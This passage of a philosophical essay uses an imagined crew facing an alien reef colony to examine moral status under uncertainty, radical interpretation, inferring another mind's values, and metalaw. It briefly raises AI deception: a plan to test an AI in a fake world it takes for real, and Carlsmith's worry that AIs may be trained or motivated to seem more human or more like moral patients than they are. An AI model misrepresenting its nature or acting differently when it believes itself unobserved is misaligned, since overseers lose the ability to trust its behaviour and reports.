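Schwitzgebel rejects the compromise of scaling a being's rights to the probability that it is a person. If each robot has a 15 per cent chance of being a person, six robots would count for 0.9 of a human, so a rescuer should save five humans instead. A hundred robots would count for 15 humans, so she should save the robots and let the five humans die. He objects that we believe the robots probably don't matter at all and possibly matter as much as we do, which is different from believing that they matter 15 per cent as much. If they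 matter fully, the compromise makes them second-class citizens, and if they don't matter, it still lets people die to save a large enough number of machines.

That objection is weaker than it seems, because any policy adopted in ignorance will look bad to someone who knows the truth. Fire insurance, for example, looks like a waste in every year without a fire. A better objection to scaled rights is that some rights can't be divided. Having 15 per cent of a right not to be killed has no obvious meaning, unless it means being protected on 15 per cent of occasions.

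*Debatable AI Persons*, a later post by Schwitzgebel on what to do if such beings already exist, discusses what he calls patchy rights, which are full rights in some areas and none in others. A being might have complete protection against assault and murder but no right to vote or reproduce. We would grant a right where withholding it would badly harm the being and granting it would risk little for us. He thinks this may be the best of the options, though still oppressive if the beings are our equals. It also suits the reef better than the other options, since the crew has to decide about one act at a time anyway. They could rule out killing the colony but still watch it, or even take a small sample.

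Schwitzgebel and Garza proposed in 2015 that we avoid the choice by creating only AIs whose moral status is clear one way or the other. This policy might halt some of the most advanced projects until philosophers and scientists agree about consciousness, and Schwitzgebel doubts that companies and governments would stick to it. The closest equivalent for the crew would have been to avoid planets where they might meet something like the colony, but they have already landed.

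### Proportionate precaution

Birch tries to manage without exact probabilities because people don't agree on any. He starts from the duty to avoid causing gratuitous suffering, whether on purpose or through negligence, which he thinks every reasonable moral view accepts. Suffering is gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible, or if the people engaged in that activity have not taken proportionate steps to prevent the suffering.

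The duty extends to what he calls *sentience candidates*. A being is a sentience candidate if the evidence makes its sentience a realistic possibility that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is sufficient to work out what might harm it and what precautions would help. Octopuses, crabs and adult insects qualify. Being unable to rule out a being's sentience is not enough, because at present there is almost nothing for which we could rule it out.

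The colony probably does not qualify as a sentience candidate, because the crew has no idea what would hurt it or spare it pain. Birch calls beings like this *investigation priorities*. They fall short of candidacy, but further research might plausibly promote them, and human activity affects them in ways that would call for precautions if they were candidates. We urgently need more evidence about them, rather than a guess about which precautions might help.

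If the research did promote the colony, the crew would have to choose precautions, and Birch offers four tests for them:

- *Permissibility in principle.* The measure must not violate basic rights or values. A plan to save the colony by stranding the crew for good would probably fail.
- *Adequacy.* It must bring the risk down to an acceptable level or, if nothing can, as far down as any permissible option will bring it. Dredging more slowly would fail if it killed the colony all the same.
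- *Reasonable necessity.* It must not cost more than adequacy requires. Closing the whole ocean to protect one reef would fail.
- *Consistency.* The crew must be able to justify treating the colony differently from other beings for which they have similar evidence, such as the crabs they boil for dinner.

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, argues that judging precautions in this way requires many changes to current practice, because decision makers have repeatedly been too confident that sentience was absent. However, the tests do not determine what level of risk is acceptable. Birch considers this a value judgement on which scientists and ethicists have no special authority. He would give it to panels of randomly chosen citizens, partly because the beings at risk cannot vote. The crew has no such panel, and is badly placed to act as one because it wants the mineral.

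Sebo thinks Birch's approach may be too conservative. He cites John Adenitire's objection that if reforms must be ones that everyone with a reasonable view can accept as fair, then anyone with a reasonable view that favours the status quo can veto them. Birch considers how likely a being is to be sentient, while Sebo would also consider the chance that something other than sentience is enough for moral status.

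This could decide whether the crew may dredge the reef. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the colony is sentient, and a 50 per cent chance that it is an agent with plans but no feelings. If only sentience counts, *p* is 2 per cent, and at a cost of 5 the crew may dredge. Now suppose that, with nothing about the colony changed, they give 10 per cent credence to the view that agency alone confers full status. That adds 5 percentage points (10 per cent of 50 per cent), so *p* rises to 7 per cent and they should abstain.

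Some philosophers distrust this second kind of caution. Brian Weatherson argues that people who hedge between moral theories make a fetish of doing the right thing, whatever it turns out to be, when they should care about the reasons for and against the act itself. This objection does not seem to apply to a crew member who sees the colony pursuing some project and wonders whether it matters that she is about to end it, because she is thinking about the project itself.

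### Asking about feelings before consciousness

McClelland (2026), in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness*, argues that precaution and avoidance both fail because of the uncertainty they were meant to handle. Precaution requires at least a rough probability of sentience, but any estimate for an AI has such a wide margin of error that we can't say with confidence which side of the threshold a system is on. Avoidance, the advice to create only clear cases, doesn't require an estimate, but it does require a line between the cases in which we are sure there is no consciousness and those in which we are not. People disagree about where to draw it. Some confidently rule out consciousness in current language models and others do not. McClelland doesn't expect the science to improve much, because he thinks consciousness resists scientific explanation in a way that nothing else does.

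McClelland proposes asking instead whether a being has *valenced* states, meaning states that are good or bad to be in. A sentient being must have such states as well as be conscious, and we can look for them without settling whether it is conscious. Sharks, for example, lack the cone cells needed to tell colours apart, so we know they do not experience colour without knowing whether they experience anything. Likewise, if a system has no states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious, it is not sentient. The wording is conditional because some people think an unfelt feeling is a contradiction. McClelland admits that valence is also hard to detect, but he expects ordinary research to make progress on it.

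If the test shows that a system has no valenced states, we need no precautions on its behalf, but if it does have them, we still do not know whether it is conscious. Protecting every system with valenced states could mean protecting a great many unconscious machines, and we would again have no way to tell which ones are conscious. McClelland therefore abandons precaution and recommends that we avoid building AI with valenced states. He accepts that this might mean giving up some useful technology, but leaves it to critics to show that progress depends on such states.

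The crew did not build the colony, so they can use only the half of his proposal that rules things out. They might test whether the colony will give up something it normally seeks, such as a good feeding site, to escape a bright light. McClelland warns that such tests may cause the suffering they are meant to detect, and that investigators may miss states that take an unfamiliar form, which seems more likely than not on an alien reef.

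Even a clear negative result might not show that the colony lacks moral status. McClelland assumes for his argument that only sentient beings have it, but Chalmers's Vulcans would fail the test, and if Chalmers is right, it would still be monstrous to kill them. A positive result may matter more than McClelland allows. If Mogensen is right that an emotion can make a life go better or worse without being felt, finding such states in the colony would be a reason to spare it, whether or not it is conscious.

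### Cheap, reversible and informative acts

These writers would disagree about whether to dredge, but most of them could agree about what to do first. Suppose *p* is 4 per cent and leaving the deposit costs 5. On the simple calculation, the crew should dredge, with an expected loss of 4. But they could first watch the colony for a month, which costs 1. Suppose watching would reveal a mind half the time if there is one, and would never give a false alarm. The crew then has a 2 per cent chance of finding a mind and leaving the deposit, which adds 0.1 to the expected loss, and a 2 per cent chance of missing a mind and dredging it, which adds 2. The total is 3.1, so it is better to watch first, even though the probability of a mind was below the threshold and watching would miss a mind half the time.

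The month is worth it because the crew can still dredge after waiting but cannot bring the colony back once it has dredged. This reasoning does not depend much on the exact figures, and it should appeal even to people who dislike using figures at all. Birch already asks for research on beings like the colony. Danaher's worry about wasted resources has little force against a precaution that uses almost none. Somebody who thinks the colony may have a right to life can welcome any delay that makes the crew less likely to violate that right by accident.

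It is not always obvious which acts qualify. Moving the colony is reversible only if the colony survives the move, and a diver who seems to do no damage might carry an infection. Gathering information can itself be wrong. One common plan for testing an AI is to put it in an artificial world that it takes for real and see what it does. Schwitzgebel points out that if the AI is a person, this looks like deception and an invasion of privacy. The crew would do something similar if they played the colony a false alarm to see whether it was frightened. It would be better to start by studying the light the colony already gives off.

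Delay also has a downside. In the example, watching for a month stops being worthwhile once that downside exceeds 1.9 units, and a stranded crew with two weeks of air cannot wait a month. They will have to act on what they already know, without being sure whether the colony is about to attack them.

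## How another mind's values can be known

To judge whether the colony is about to attack, the crew would need to know what it wants. Asking won't help until they can understand the answer. Philosophers call the task of working out a stranger's beliefs, desires and meanings from behaviour alone *radical interpretation*. It grew out of a puzzle posed by the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* summarises the puzzle, in which a translator has to make sense of a completely unknown language by watching what its speakers do and what is going on around them. Quine thought no translation could be uniquely correct.

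His student Donald Davidson asked how the translator could begin. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, Davidson (1974) imagines that a ketch sails by and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." The two boats differ in where the second mast stands. She may have mistaken one boat for the other, or she may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If she has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more likely. Davidson uses this example to show that we work out meaning and belief together, since you need to know what she believes to tell what she means, and the other way round. You already understand nearly every other word your companion uses, whereas the crew would have to work out everything about the colony at once.

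In "Radical Interpretation" (1974), David Lewis asked how an interpreter who knew all the physical facts about a man named Karl could work out what he believes and wants, and what his words mean. More observation could not help her, so she needs principles that connect the physical facts to a mind. One of Lewis's principles was that the beliefs and desires she attributes to Karl should make sense of what he does. Another was that they should mostly be the ones he ought to have, which in practice means the ones we have, or would have in his place.

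### Whether a mind must agree with us

Davidson drew a much bolder conclusion. He made the argument about beliefs in 1974 and extended it to values in a 1984 lecture, which appears in a later collection, *Problems of Rationality* (Davidson 2004). It can be set out like this:

1. Evidence about what a creature means, believes or wants counts as evidence only if we assume something about the other two.
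2. At the start we know none of the three, so we have to make some general assumption about the creature.
3. The only assumption that gets us started is that the creature is mostly right and reasonable by our own lights. This is the *principle of charity*.
4. So any creature we manage to interpret will turn out to agree with us about a great deal, including its leading values.
5. A creature that we could not understand in our own terms, even in principle, has no thoughts.
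6. So every creature with thoughts shares most of our plainest beliefs and our leading values.

If this is right, nobody could identify a mind whose values were wholly unknown. The crew would either come to understand the colony and find it fairly like themselves, or fail and have no grounds for believing it has thoughts. Davidson accepts that people disagree, but he thinks they must agree on a good deal else before we can say what they disagree about.

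Premise 3 is too strong. In 1973 the philosopher Richard Grandy described a man, Paul, who arrives at a party and says that the man with a martini is a philosopher. The man in front of Paul is drinking water from a martini glass and is not a philosopher. The only guest who does have a martini is a philosopher, but he is out in the garden, where Paul cannot see him. Paul is obviously talking about the man in front of him and has made an understandable mistake, but an interpreter who wanted to make Paul right as often as possible would take him to mean the man in the garden. Grandy proposed a *principle of humanity* instead: we should suppose that a speaker's beliefs and desires are connected to each other and to the world in much the way ours are. According to notes from Lander University, the aim under this principle is to maximise intelligibility, rather than truth as under the principle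 of charity.

Davidson can account for Paul's case because he allows for errors that we can explain. The two principles give different results when errors are widespread. If the colony senses electric currents, and every good conductor in its bay was a living animal until the crew arrived, it might believe that probes, anchors and cables are all alive. It would be wrong about nearly everything the crew had brought, but the crew could see exactly why. Grandy's principle lets them recognise a mind that disagrees with them about a great deal, provided they can follow how it came to disagree and it reasons more or less as they do.

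### From beliefs to values

Agreement in belief also does not carry over to values as easily as premise 4 suggests. Davidson extends charity to values because he thinks the things we believe in and value cause our attitudes. On his view, to find out what you want, I have to find something that affects us both and assume that it makes you want roughly what it makes me want. But the same rain can convince both a farmer and a picnicker that it is raining while pleasing only the farmer. The picnicker still understands the farmer easily, just as a vegetarian understands why a wolf wants a deer.

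This difference arises because a creature's success is evidence that its beliefs are true, but not that its aims are right. A creature with mostly false beliefs about rocks would keep running into them, whereas a creature can pursue almost any aim efficiently. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides charity into a principle of coherence and a principle of correspondence, roughly that a speaker's attitudes hang together and that they fit the world. Coherence applies to values well enough, since a mind whose wants changed at random every second would be impossible to interpret. Correspondence applies to values only if there are facts about value for our wants to fit. Davidson thinks there are, because he holds that value judgements are objectively true or false, but anyone who doubts this can accept his account of belief without extending it to values.

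Davidson could answer that the farmer and the picnicker both want to eat, stay warm and have company, and that we can understand their difference over the rain only because of this shared background. That is plausible for two humans, but the colony might share very little with the crew, perhaps only a preference for getting what it wants. The crew could be sure of that preference and still have no idea whether the colony minds killing divers.

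### What the dismantled probe shows

Davidson's practical method starts from choices. In one of his examples, a climber wants to see into the next valley. One mountain is easy but may not have the view, while the other is harder but certainly has it. Suppose she rates the easy climb with the view at 10, the hard climb at 5 and the easy climb without the view at 0. She should then choose the easy mountain if she thinks its chance of a view is better than even, so if she chooses the hard one, she must think the chance is even or worse. But if she likes steep rock and rates the hard climb at 8, she would choose it even if she thought the easy mountain had a 75 per cent chance of a view.

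An observer who sees enough of an agent's choices can separate the two explanations. Davidson relies on work by Frank Ramsey and Richard Jeffrey, who showed how to calculate the strength of an agent's beliefs and desires from its preferences alone. The crew cannot meet the method's two requirements. The agent's preferences must fit the pattern of a rational agent's, and Davidson's version begins by finding out which of two sentences the agent would rather have true. The crew does not know whether the colony has sentences.

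All they have so far is a probe in pieces. Here are four explanations, with something each would lead them to expect if the colony is reasonably good at getting what it wants:

| Explanation | What the colony wanted | What it might do with a second probe |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | To find out what the probe was | Ignore it if it is identical |
| Hunger | Metal for its branches | Strip the metal and leave the plastic |
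| Defence | To get rid of an intruder | Stop as soon as the probe retreats |
| Bungled help | To mend the probe, or free whatever seemed trapped in it | Try a gentler method, or leave a healthy-looking probe alone |

Suppose the crew sends an identical probe and the colony ignores it. This suggests curiosity, but other motives could also explain it. A hungry colony might have had enough metal, a defensive one might have learned that probes are harmless, and a helpful one might have noticed that its help was not working. Further tests would narrow the possibilities, as long as the crew keeps assuming that the colony is reasonably competent.

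*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that without some such assumption, no amount of testing is enough to establish what an agent wants. The paper describes an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function gives a value to each action in each situation, and so represents what the agent wants. The planner turns those values into behaviour, and includes all the agent's skill, bias and stupidity. The result is a policy *π*, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

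For any behaviour *π* and any reward function *R*, some planner produces *π* when given *R*. The proof is to choose the planner that ignores *R* and always produces *π*. So the crew could know everything the colony would ever do and still be unable to rule out any set of values.

That planner is plainly contrived, but preferring the simplest explanation is not enough to identify an agent's values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and values together. They find that some of the simplest pairs are absurd. In one, the agent wants nothing and just does what it does. In another, its only desire at each moment is to do exactly what it is doing. They also show that any sensible explanation has an opposite that is about equally simple. If the agent's values are all reversed and the planner pursues the worst outcome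 instead of the best, the behaviour stays the same. Simplicity therefore cannot distinguish a colony that wants divers dead and is good at killing them from one that wants them safe but always chooses the actions that harm them most.

They also conjecture that the explanation we would find reasonable is more complex than the absurd ones, because a reasonable account of human error must contain a lot of detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to include the reason.

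The same trick works in physics, since we can always add two changes to a theory that cancel each other out, but it hardly matters there because the altered theory makes the same predictions. It would not matter to the crew either if they only wanted to predict the colony. The post *preferences as an instinctive stance* distinguishes predicting someone from satisfying their preferences. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommended treating things as if they had beliefs and desires because this helps us to predict them, but we may also want to know someone's preferences so that we can satisfy them. The crew needs to know what would wrong the colony, and for that purpose the difference between a set of values and its opposite matters greatly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that if you know nothing about what someone values, then whatever you do, there are some values by which your choice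 falls short of the best by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Despite these difficulties, people work out what others want every day. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what people are likely to want and what counts as a sensible way to get it. These assumptions vary somewhat even among humans. They cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. Nobody knows which of these assumptions would hold for a reef.

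The crew could argue that natural selection would presumably eliminate a creature that always defeated its own purposes, but this holds only if survival is one of those purposes. A colony that wanted to die but always acted in ways that kept it alive would survive too. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly note that human goals are certainly not the same as what evolution selects for. The crew will probably have to assume that the colony does not systematically defeat its own purposes, and remember that this is an assumption.

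### Reading too much and seeing too little

People who apply human assumptions to other creatures sometimes see feelings that are not there. In *Gentleness and the artificial Other*, Carlsmith (2024) compares two men who sought out wild animals. The filmmaker Craig Foster dived every day in a kelp forest off South Africa and kept visiting the same octopus. One day he moved his hand towards her and she reached out and touched it. Later she rode on his hand and sat on his chest while he stroked her. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, petting, filming and talking to them. He refused to put an electric fence around his camp. In 2003 one of the bears killed and ate him and his girlfriend.

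A man who helped clean up the site said Treadwell had acted as if he were working with "people wearing bear costumes". Werner Herzog, who made a documentary from the footage, saw no kinship or mercy in the bears' faces, only a "half-bored interest in food".

After twelve summers, Treadwell had much more evidence about his bears than Foster ever had about his octopus, and all of it seemed to show that the bears accepted him. But an animal that is fond of you and one that merely tolerates you will behave alike on most days. Foster may have been projecting too, since an octopus might sit on a warm chest for reasons that have nothing to do with friendship. The difference is in how much each man risked by trusting his reading of the animal. Treadwell risked his life, while Foster, as Carlsmith points out, had little to fear from an octopus. Foster also let her decide how close to come, so he could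 be wrong about her feelings without much harm to either of them.

Herzog's reading is open to the same doubt, because a bear's face is no more reliable a guide to indifference than to love. Carlsmith also thinks bears are strong candidates for moral status whether or not they care about us. A diver who decides that the colony is an empty machine because it once took a probe apart is guessing about its mind, as Treadwell guessed about the bears' minds.

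The opposite error is failing to recognize a mind at all. Szocik and Abylkasymova (2022), in *If extraterrestrial intelligence exists, it is unable to recognize humans*, imagine aliens making this mistake about us. They suggest that human intelligence evolved to make up for our lack of claws, armour and other natural equipment. Aliens who solved the same problems with their bodies might see us as we see fish, and not recognize our buildings or mathematics as signs of intelligence. They would have no reason to hate us, but they might kill a few people while landing and notice it as little as we notice crushing insects on a road.

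This is a little hard to believe of visitors who arrive in a spacecraft, because anyone who builds vehicles should suspect that the cars in a car park were made by thinking beings. The story is still awkward for Davidson, because if these aliens accepted his fifth premise and had given up on interpreting us, they would wrongly conclude that we have no thoughts.

He would reply that the premise concerns creatures nobody could understand *in principle*, and that the aliens haven't tried hard enough. That saves the premise, but the crew can never use it to show that the colony has no mind, because after a year of failure they cannot tell whether the colony is impossible to understand or merely difficult. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* describes Davidson as starting from the constraints on a successful interpreter and inferring from them what correct attributions of belief require.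 Some of those constraints may be facts only about the interpreter.

Davidson considered a case like this. Suppose we can translate Saturnian, and the Saturnians tell us they can translate Plutonian, which we cannot. He answers that we would begin to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnians. Perhaps we would at first. But if the Saturnians regularly talked to Plutonians and came away knowing when the next Plutonian ship would arrive and what it would carry, it would be stubborn to keep denying that Plutonians speak.

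Rakić and Katić (2025), in *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, go further and suggest that there may be beings around us whom we cannot perceive at all, with moralities we cannot comprehend. We might be in the position of a worm, which may feel the effects of what people do without perceiving people as they are. However, the superior morality Rakić and Katić describe is quite familiar. Beings with such a morality would live up to their own principles more reliably than we do and extend their concern to more kinds of being. Rakić and Katić also rank unknown beings as morally more or less advanced than humans, which requires a scale that applies to both.

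A more modest version of their idea is easier to defend. The crew might be able to understand the colony's rules if somebody explained them, but unable to see the colony following them. Perhaps each branch owes its neighbour a turn in the best current, and a turn lasts forty years. The crew would not notice this in the time they have. Slower recordings might reveal it, though, so the obstacle would be the crew's patience and equipment, not a morality beyond human understanding.

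### Minds that mislead

Even an honest mind is hard to read, and one that hides its thoughts is harder. Near the end of his *Anthropology* (1798), Kant imagined rational beings on another planet who could think only aloud. He could not see how they would live together in peace unless they were as pure as angels. Humans like to find out what others are thinking while keeping their own thoughts to themselves, and Kant thought this habit gradually leads from concealment to lying.

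The colony could be one of Kant's beings. The light that passes between its parts may be its thinking, visible to anyone, rather than a set of messages. In that case the colony could not hide its intentions, although the crew would still have to learn to read them. It might also not know that visitors can think one thing and signal another.

The colony could also be a liar. Davidson's account puts some limit on how much it could lie, because an interpreter can learn a language only if she can often tell when its speakers believe what they are saying. If the colony lied about everything, the crew would never learn enough of its language to be deceived. But it could tell the truth about tides, rocks and weather for years and lie only about what it plans to do with the next diver. Its honesty about the tides would give the crew a reason to believe the lie.

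A signal can mislead even when its sender doesn't intend to deceive. Some female fireflies copy the flashes of other species and eat the males that respond, though few people think the females have a theory about what the males believe. Carlsmith has a similar worry about artificial minds, because developers train them to seem human, and the AIs may also have incentives to seem more human, or more like moral patients, than they are. In such cases, the friendly behaviour we would naturally rely on is the least informative, because it would appear whether or not the sender was friendly.

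### Which evidence should count most

The crew should therefore look for conduct that a friendly mind would be much more likely to produce than a hostile or indifferent one. Suppose they think it equally likely that the colony is friendly or hostile. It makes a pattern of light that they have come to read as a welcome. A friendly colony would do this nine times out of ten, but so would a hostile one that wanted to lure a diver in, so the odds remain even. Then a diver's line snags on a rich feeding site, and the colony abandons the site to let her go. If a friendly colony would do this six times out of ten and a hostile one only once, the odds that it is friendly rise to six to one, or about 86 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why *costly conduct* is better evidence than a greeting. (How sure the crew must be of danger before using force is a separate matter.)

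Sacrifice has two weaknesses as evidence of a mind's values. A patient enemy may give up something it values if it expects to gain more later, so giving up a feeding site proves less if the colony hopes to get the whole ship. The crew also has to know how much the site matters to the colony, which is already a judgement about the colony's values. They could estimate this from how hard the colony works to keep the site when no diver is around.

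*Conduct when unobserved* helps to show whether the colony is putting on an act for the crew. Treadwell's close-range footage of the bears showed only how they behaved when he was there. If the crew recorded the colony from orbit before it could have known about them, those recordings may be their best evidence of this kind. Hidden cameras are less reliable because nobody knows whether the colony can sense them, and they also invade its privacy if it is a person.

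The third kind of evidence is the *correction of misunderstandings*. If the crew repeats a light pattern with a mistake in it and the colony keeps sending back the right version, the colony may be trying to make itself understood, or it may just be reacting to a pattern that is slightly off, as a bird might to a badly copied song. Correction is much better evidence when the colony loses something by it. Suppose the crew stays out of the bay because it wrongly believes the colony needs all of it, and the colony then finds a way to show that it needs only half. A deceiver would have left the mistake uncorrected to keep the whole bay.

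When a mind corrects itself, it gives some indication of which of its acts were mistakes, which also helps with the difficulty that Armstrong and Mindermann raised. They warn that people's judgements of their own rationality are unstable and can depend on how the question is put, so the colony's view of its own conduct might not be conclusive either, but it would still be useful. If the colony took the probe apart while trying to mend it, a later attempt to return the pieces might show the crew that the damage was a mistake.

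## Following another mind's wishes and leaving it alone

Most people already have a rule for dealing with strangers, the golden rule of treating others as you would like to be treated. Versions of it appear in the Mahabharata, the Talmud and the Gospels, and Freitas (1979) collects several more in *Xenology*, a book on alien life and how to deal with it. The rule is a good shortcut among humans because other people mostly want what we would want in their place. It works less well when bodies and needs differ. A diver trapped on the seabed would want somebody to lift her into the air, but if she lifted a branch of the colony into the air, she would probably kill it.

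In September 1956, a year before the first satellite was launched, the American lawyer Andrew Haley told an astronautical congress in Rome that all human law had dealt with relations between humans. If we treated a different kind of being as we would like to be treated, he said, we might destroy it. He proposed *metalaw*, a law for all intelligent beings, whose first rule was to treat others as *they* wish to be treated. Time magazine reported the speech the following week.

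Doyle (2024), in the biography *Andrew G. Haley*, describes how the congress received Haley's proposal. Antonio Ambrosini, a retired professor of air law, said that the law's existing principles were enough. He thought Haley was proposing "Do unto others as you would have them do unto you", and pointed out that Christ had already said this. Haley replied that the professor had "not the slightest idea what I said".

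Ambrosini had missed the change of pronoun, but he had a point. He also cited the Roman maxim that we should live honourably, harm nobody and give each his own. "Harm nobody" needs no change to apply to the colony, provided we remember that different things harm a reef and a diver. The golden rule also works if we apply it more abstractly. The diver would not want strangers to handle her according to their own tastes, so she should not handle the colony according to hers. Read this way, the golden rule leads to Haley's rule, and his real objection is to people who apply it too literally.

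### Unknown wishes and cruel ones

Haley's rule gives no guidance to somebody who does not know what the other being wants, and the crew may be in that position for years. Finding out can also do damage because, as Freitas points out, we may have to interact with aliens to learn their wishes. The space lawyer George Robinson, whom Freitas quotes, asked who should decide what counts as an injury. If we decide, we are using human standards again, but if the aliens alone decide, we lose our say in a relationship that involves us too.

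According to Radulescu (2025), in *Making Outer Space Legal*, Haley's partial answer was to let a ship land only after the inhabitants had invited it and it was clear that landing would injure neither side. He thought it would be better to destroy mankind than to break these conditions, which is hard to take seriously as practical advice. Still, his conditions show that following his rule means staying away when the inhabitants' wishes are unknown.

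The rule also gives bad guidance when the other being's wishes are greedy or cruel. S. W. Greenwood, another early writer on metalaw, asked what an astronaut should do if an alien wanted his ship, his equipment and his crew. Haley was not very worried, because he expected aliens to be either weak enough for us to restrain or so far ahead of us that they would have nothing to fear and would be kind. Freitas (1977), in *The Legal Rights of Extraterrestrials*, objects that this avoids the problem by assumption, and he would allow reasonable force against a hostile visitor.

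In *Metalaw* (2021), the criminal lawyer and judge Michael Bohlander adapts a nastier case from Patricia Sterns. Humans and aliens have won a war as allies. The aliens customarily enslave and eat the defeated, and would be irreparably offended if the humans refused to join them. Haley's rule seems to require the humans to take part. But the humans don't want to be asked, so the same rule seems to require the aliens not to ask. Bohlander concludes that the two duties cancel out.

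He makes this sound more general than it is. If the colony wants quiet and the crew want somewhere to moor their boat, each can give the other what it wants. The rule breaks down only when wishes conflict, as when two people at a door each insist that the other go first. Unfortunately, conflicts are what people mostly need rules for. As Bohlander says, this one names no judge and gives no help in finding a compromise. It also has nothing to say about the defeated, who presumably have wishes of their own. (Whether outsiders may use force to stop such a practice is a separate question.)

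### Fasan's eleven rules

In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan published *Relations with Alien Intelligences*, the first full-length book on metalaw. He did not leave everything to the other side's wishes. He proposed eleven rules for all intelligent species, in order of priority:

1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No species has to obey a rule if obeying it would be suicide.
3. All intelligent species have, in principle, equal rights and value.
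4. Each has a right to self-determination.
5. Each must avoid harming the others.
6. Each is entitled to its own living space.
7. Each may defend itself against harmful acts.
8. Preserving one species comes before developing another.
9. Whoever does damage must repair it.
10. Agreements are binding.
11. Helping another species is an ethical principle, but not a legal duty.

These rules deal with some of the hard cases. The astronaut can refuse to hand over his crew, and the allies can refuse to eat anyone, since the rules also protect the defeated species. Bohlander argues that the rules therefore restrict Haley's rule and do not just spell it out in more detail.

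Fasan derived the rules from Kant's *categorical imperative*, which tells us to act only on principles that could serve as laws for everyone. Freitas gives the example of someone contemplating murder, who should ask whether he would want everybody to murder. He would not, because he would soon be killed himself. Fasan also assumed five things about the beings concerned. They are alive, in the sense that they build up order inside themselves. They have intelligence, consciousness, free will and empathy. Each side can physically detect the other, they exist or act in three-dimensional space, and they have at least some will to live.

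Rule 6 follows because beings in three-dimensional space need some of that space. Rule 9 follows because if species could do damage without repairing it, nobody would feel secure and the victims might retaliate.

The argument for equality is weaker. Fasan says that the will to live prevents any species from considering itself inferior, and that none may consider itself superior because then every species could. But a mother who would die for her child still wants to live, and a species might similarly believe that another mattered more. Fasan's objection to superiority works only against a species that claims it simply for being itself. A species could still claim superiority for a reason it would accept from anyone, such as being able to suffer when the other species cannot.

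A bigger problem is that the crew do not know whether the colony is conscious, free or capable of empathy, so they cannot tell whether the rules cover it. In *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, Korbitz (2010) raises a similar worry that alien machines might be intelligent without being sentient, free or mortal.

Bohlander attacks the Kantian foundation. Kant refused to base the golden rule on his imperative, and he held that we may not lie even to a murderer who asks where his victim is. But Fasan does not need Kant's view about the murderer, and Bohlander himself suspects that Kant misapplied his own principle, since his answer sacrifices the victim to keep the principle pure.

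He also argues that rules 7 and 8 together might justify exterminating another species. This reads too much into rule 8, which puts one species' survival ahead of another's *development*, not ahead of its survival. Rule 2 is more dangerous because it releases a species from every rule below it, including the rule against harm, whenever obeying would be fatal.

Freitas objected instead that Kant divided beings into the rational and the non-rational, and so overlooked minds of a higher order than ours. He thought the imperative could not govern relations between minds of different orders, just as it could not guide our dealings with a beehive. He replaced it with what he called thermoethics, which holds that living things should always act to minimise the total entropy, or disorder, of the universe. This gives three duties, in order of priority: do not destroy, preserve what exists, and create.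 Thermoethics keeps many of Fasan's rules but drops equality. Under it, beings that produce more order have greater rights, and a lesser species should willingly submit to what a greater one does to it, provided the information gained outweighs the disorder suffered.

The beehive comparison is unconvincing. The imperative fails with bees because they cannot follow an argument, but a much cleverer species could follow ours, and we could follow at least some of theirs. The physics is also a problem, because living things lower their own entropy only by raising the entropy of their surroundings by a larger amount. A species that wanted to minimise total entropy should therefore do as little as possible. The rule of submission would also require the colony to let the crew dissect it if their notes were good enough.

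Bohlander's broadest complaint is that humans have written all of metalaw from human experience alone, so nobody can say whether it is universal. This is true, but it matters less to the crew, who only need to know how humans ought to act. Bohlander himself thinks that is the question we should ask for now.

### Niceness and boundaries

Carlsmith's essay *Being nicer than Clippy* (2024) begins from a weaker version of Haley's idea. Clippy is an imaginary artificial mind, familiar from Eliezer Yudkowsky's writings on the dangers of AI, that wants to turn everything into paperclips and would use our atoms to do it. Carlsmith thinks we differ from Clippy in more than our taste in objects. A nice agent gives some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake. If aliens do not want to die, that is a reason not to kill them, whatever we think of their plans. He also thinks we should help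 them on their own terms when we would give up little by doing so.

A preference with *some* weight can still be outweighed by other considerations. Greenwood's astronaut has a reason to give the alien what it wants, but much better reasons to keep his crew. Carlsmith rejects the view that we should simply satisfy everyone's preferences, partly because of what sadists prefer, but his version doesn't specify how much weight a preference should get. If the weight depended on strength of desire, one sufficiently obsessive person's wishes about everyone's gardens could override those of all the neighbors.

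In practice we rarely do such sums, because we settle most of these questions with boundaries. Within limits, people may do what they like with their own bodies, homes and possessions. Carlsmith calls a wish about what somebody else does inside her own sphere a *meddling preference*. You may call the police if your neighbour throws stones at your windows. You may also wish she wouldn't fill her own living room with ugly furniture, but that is her decision.

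Carlsmith's main example is an imagined group of humans who like paperclips. The sect arose in the 1960s and has grown since. Its members are kind, cooperative and scrupulously law-abiding, and they mostly want to spend their money on making paperclips. They keep neat stacks of boxes in their gardens and garages, and the richer members own warehouses. Carlsmith sees no reason for a liberal society to treat them any differently from their neighbors who collect stamps or listen to noise music.

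He then makes them powerful. They are cleverer, more productive and better organised than everybody else, and everyone is richer and healthier because of them. They come to own more and more of the world's capital without breaking a law or cheating anyone, and analysts expect that within decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined. Suppose we somehow know that they will go on respecting everybody's rights. The rest of us will have secure and ample space for whatever we enjoy, but most of the future's resources will become paperclips.

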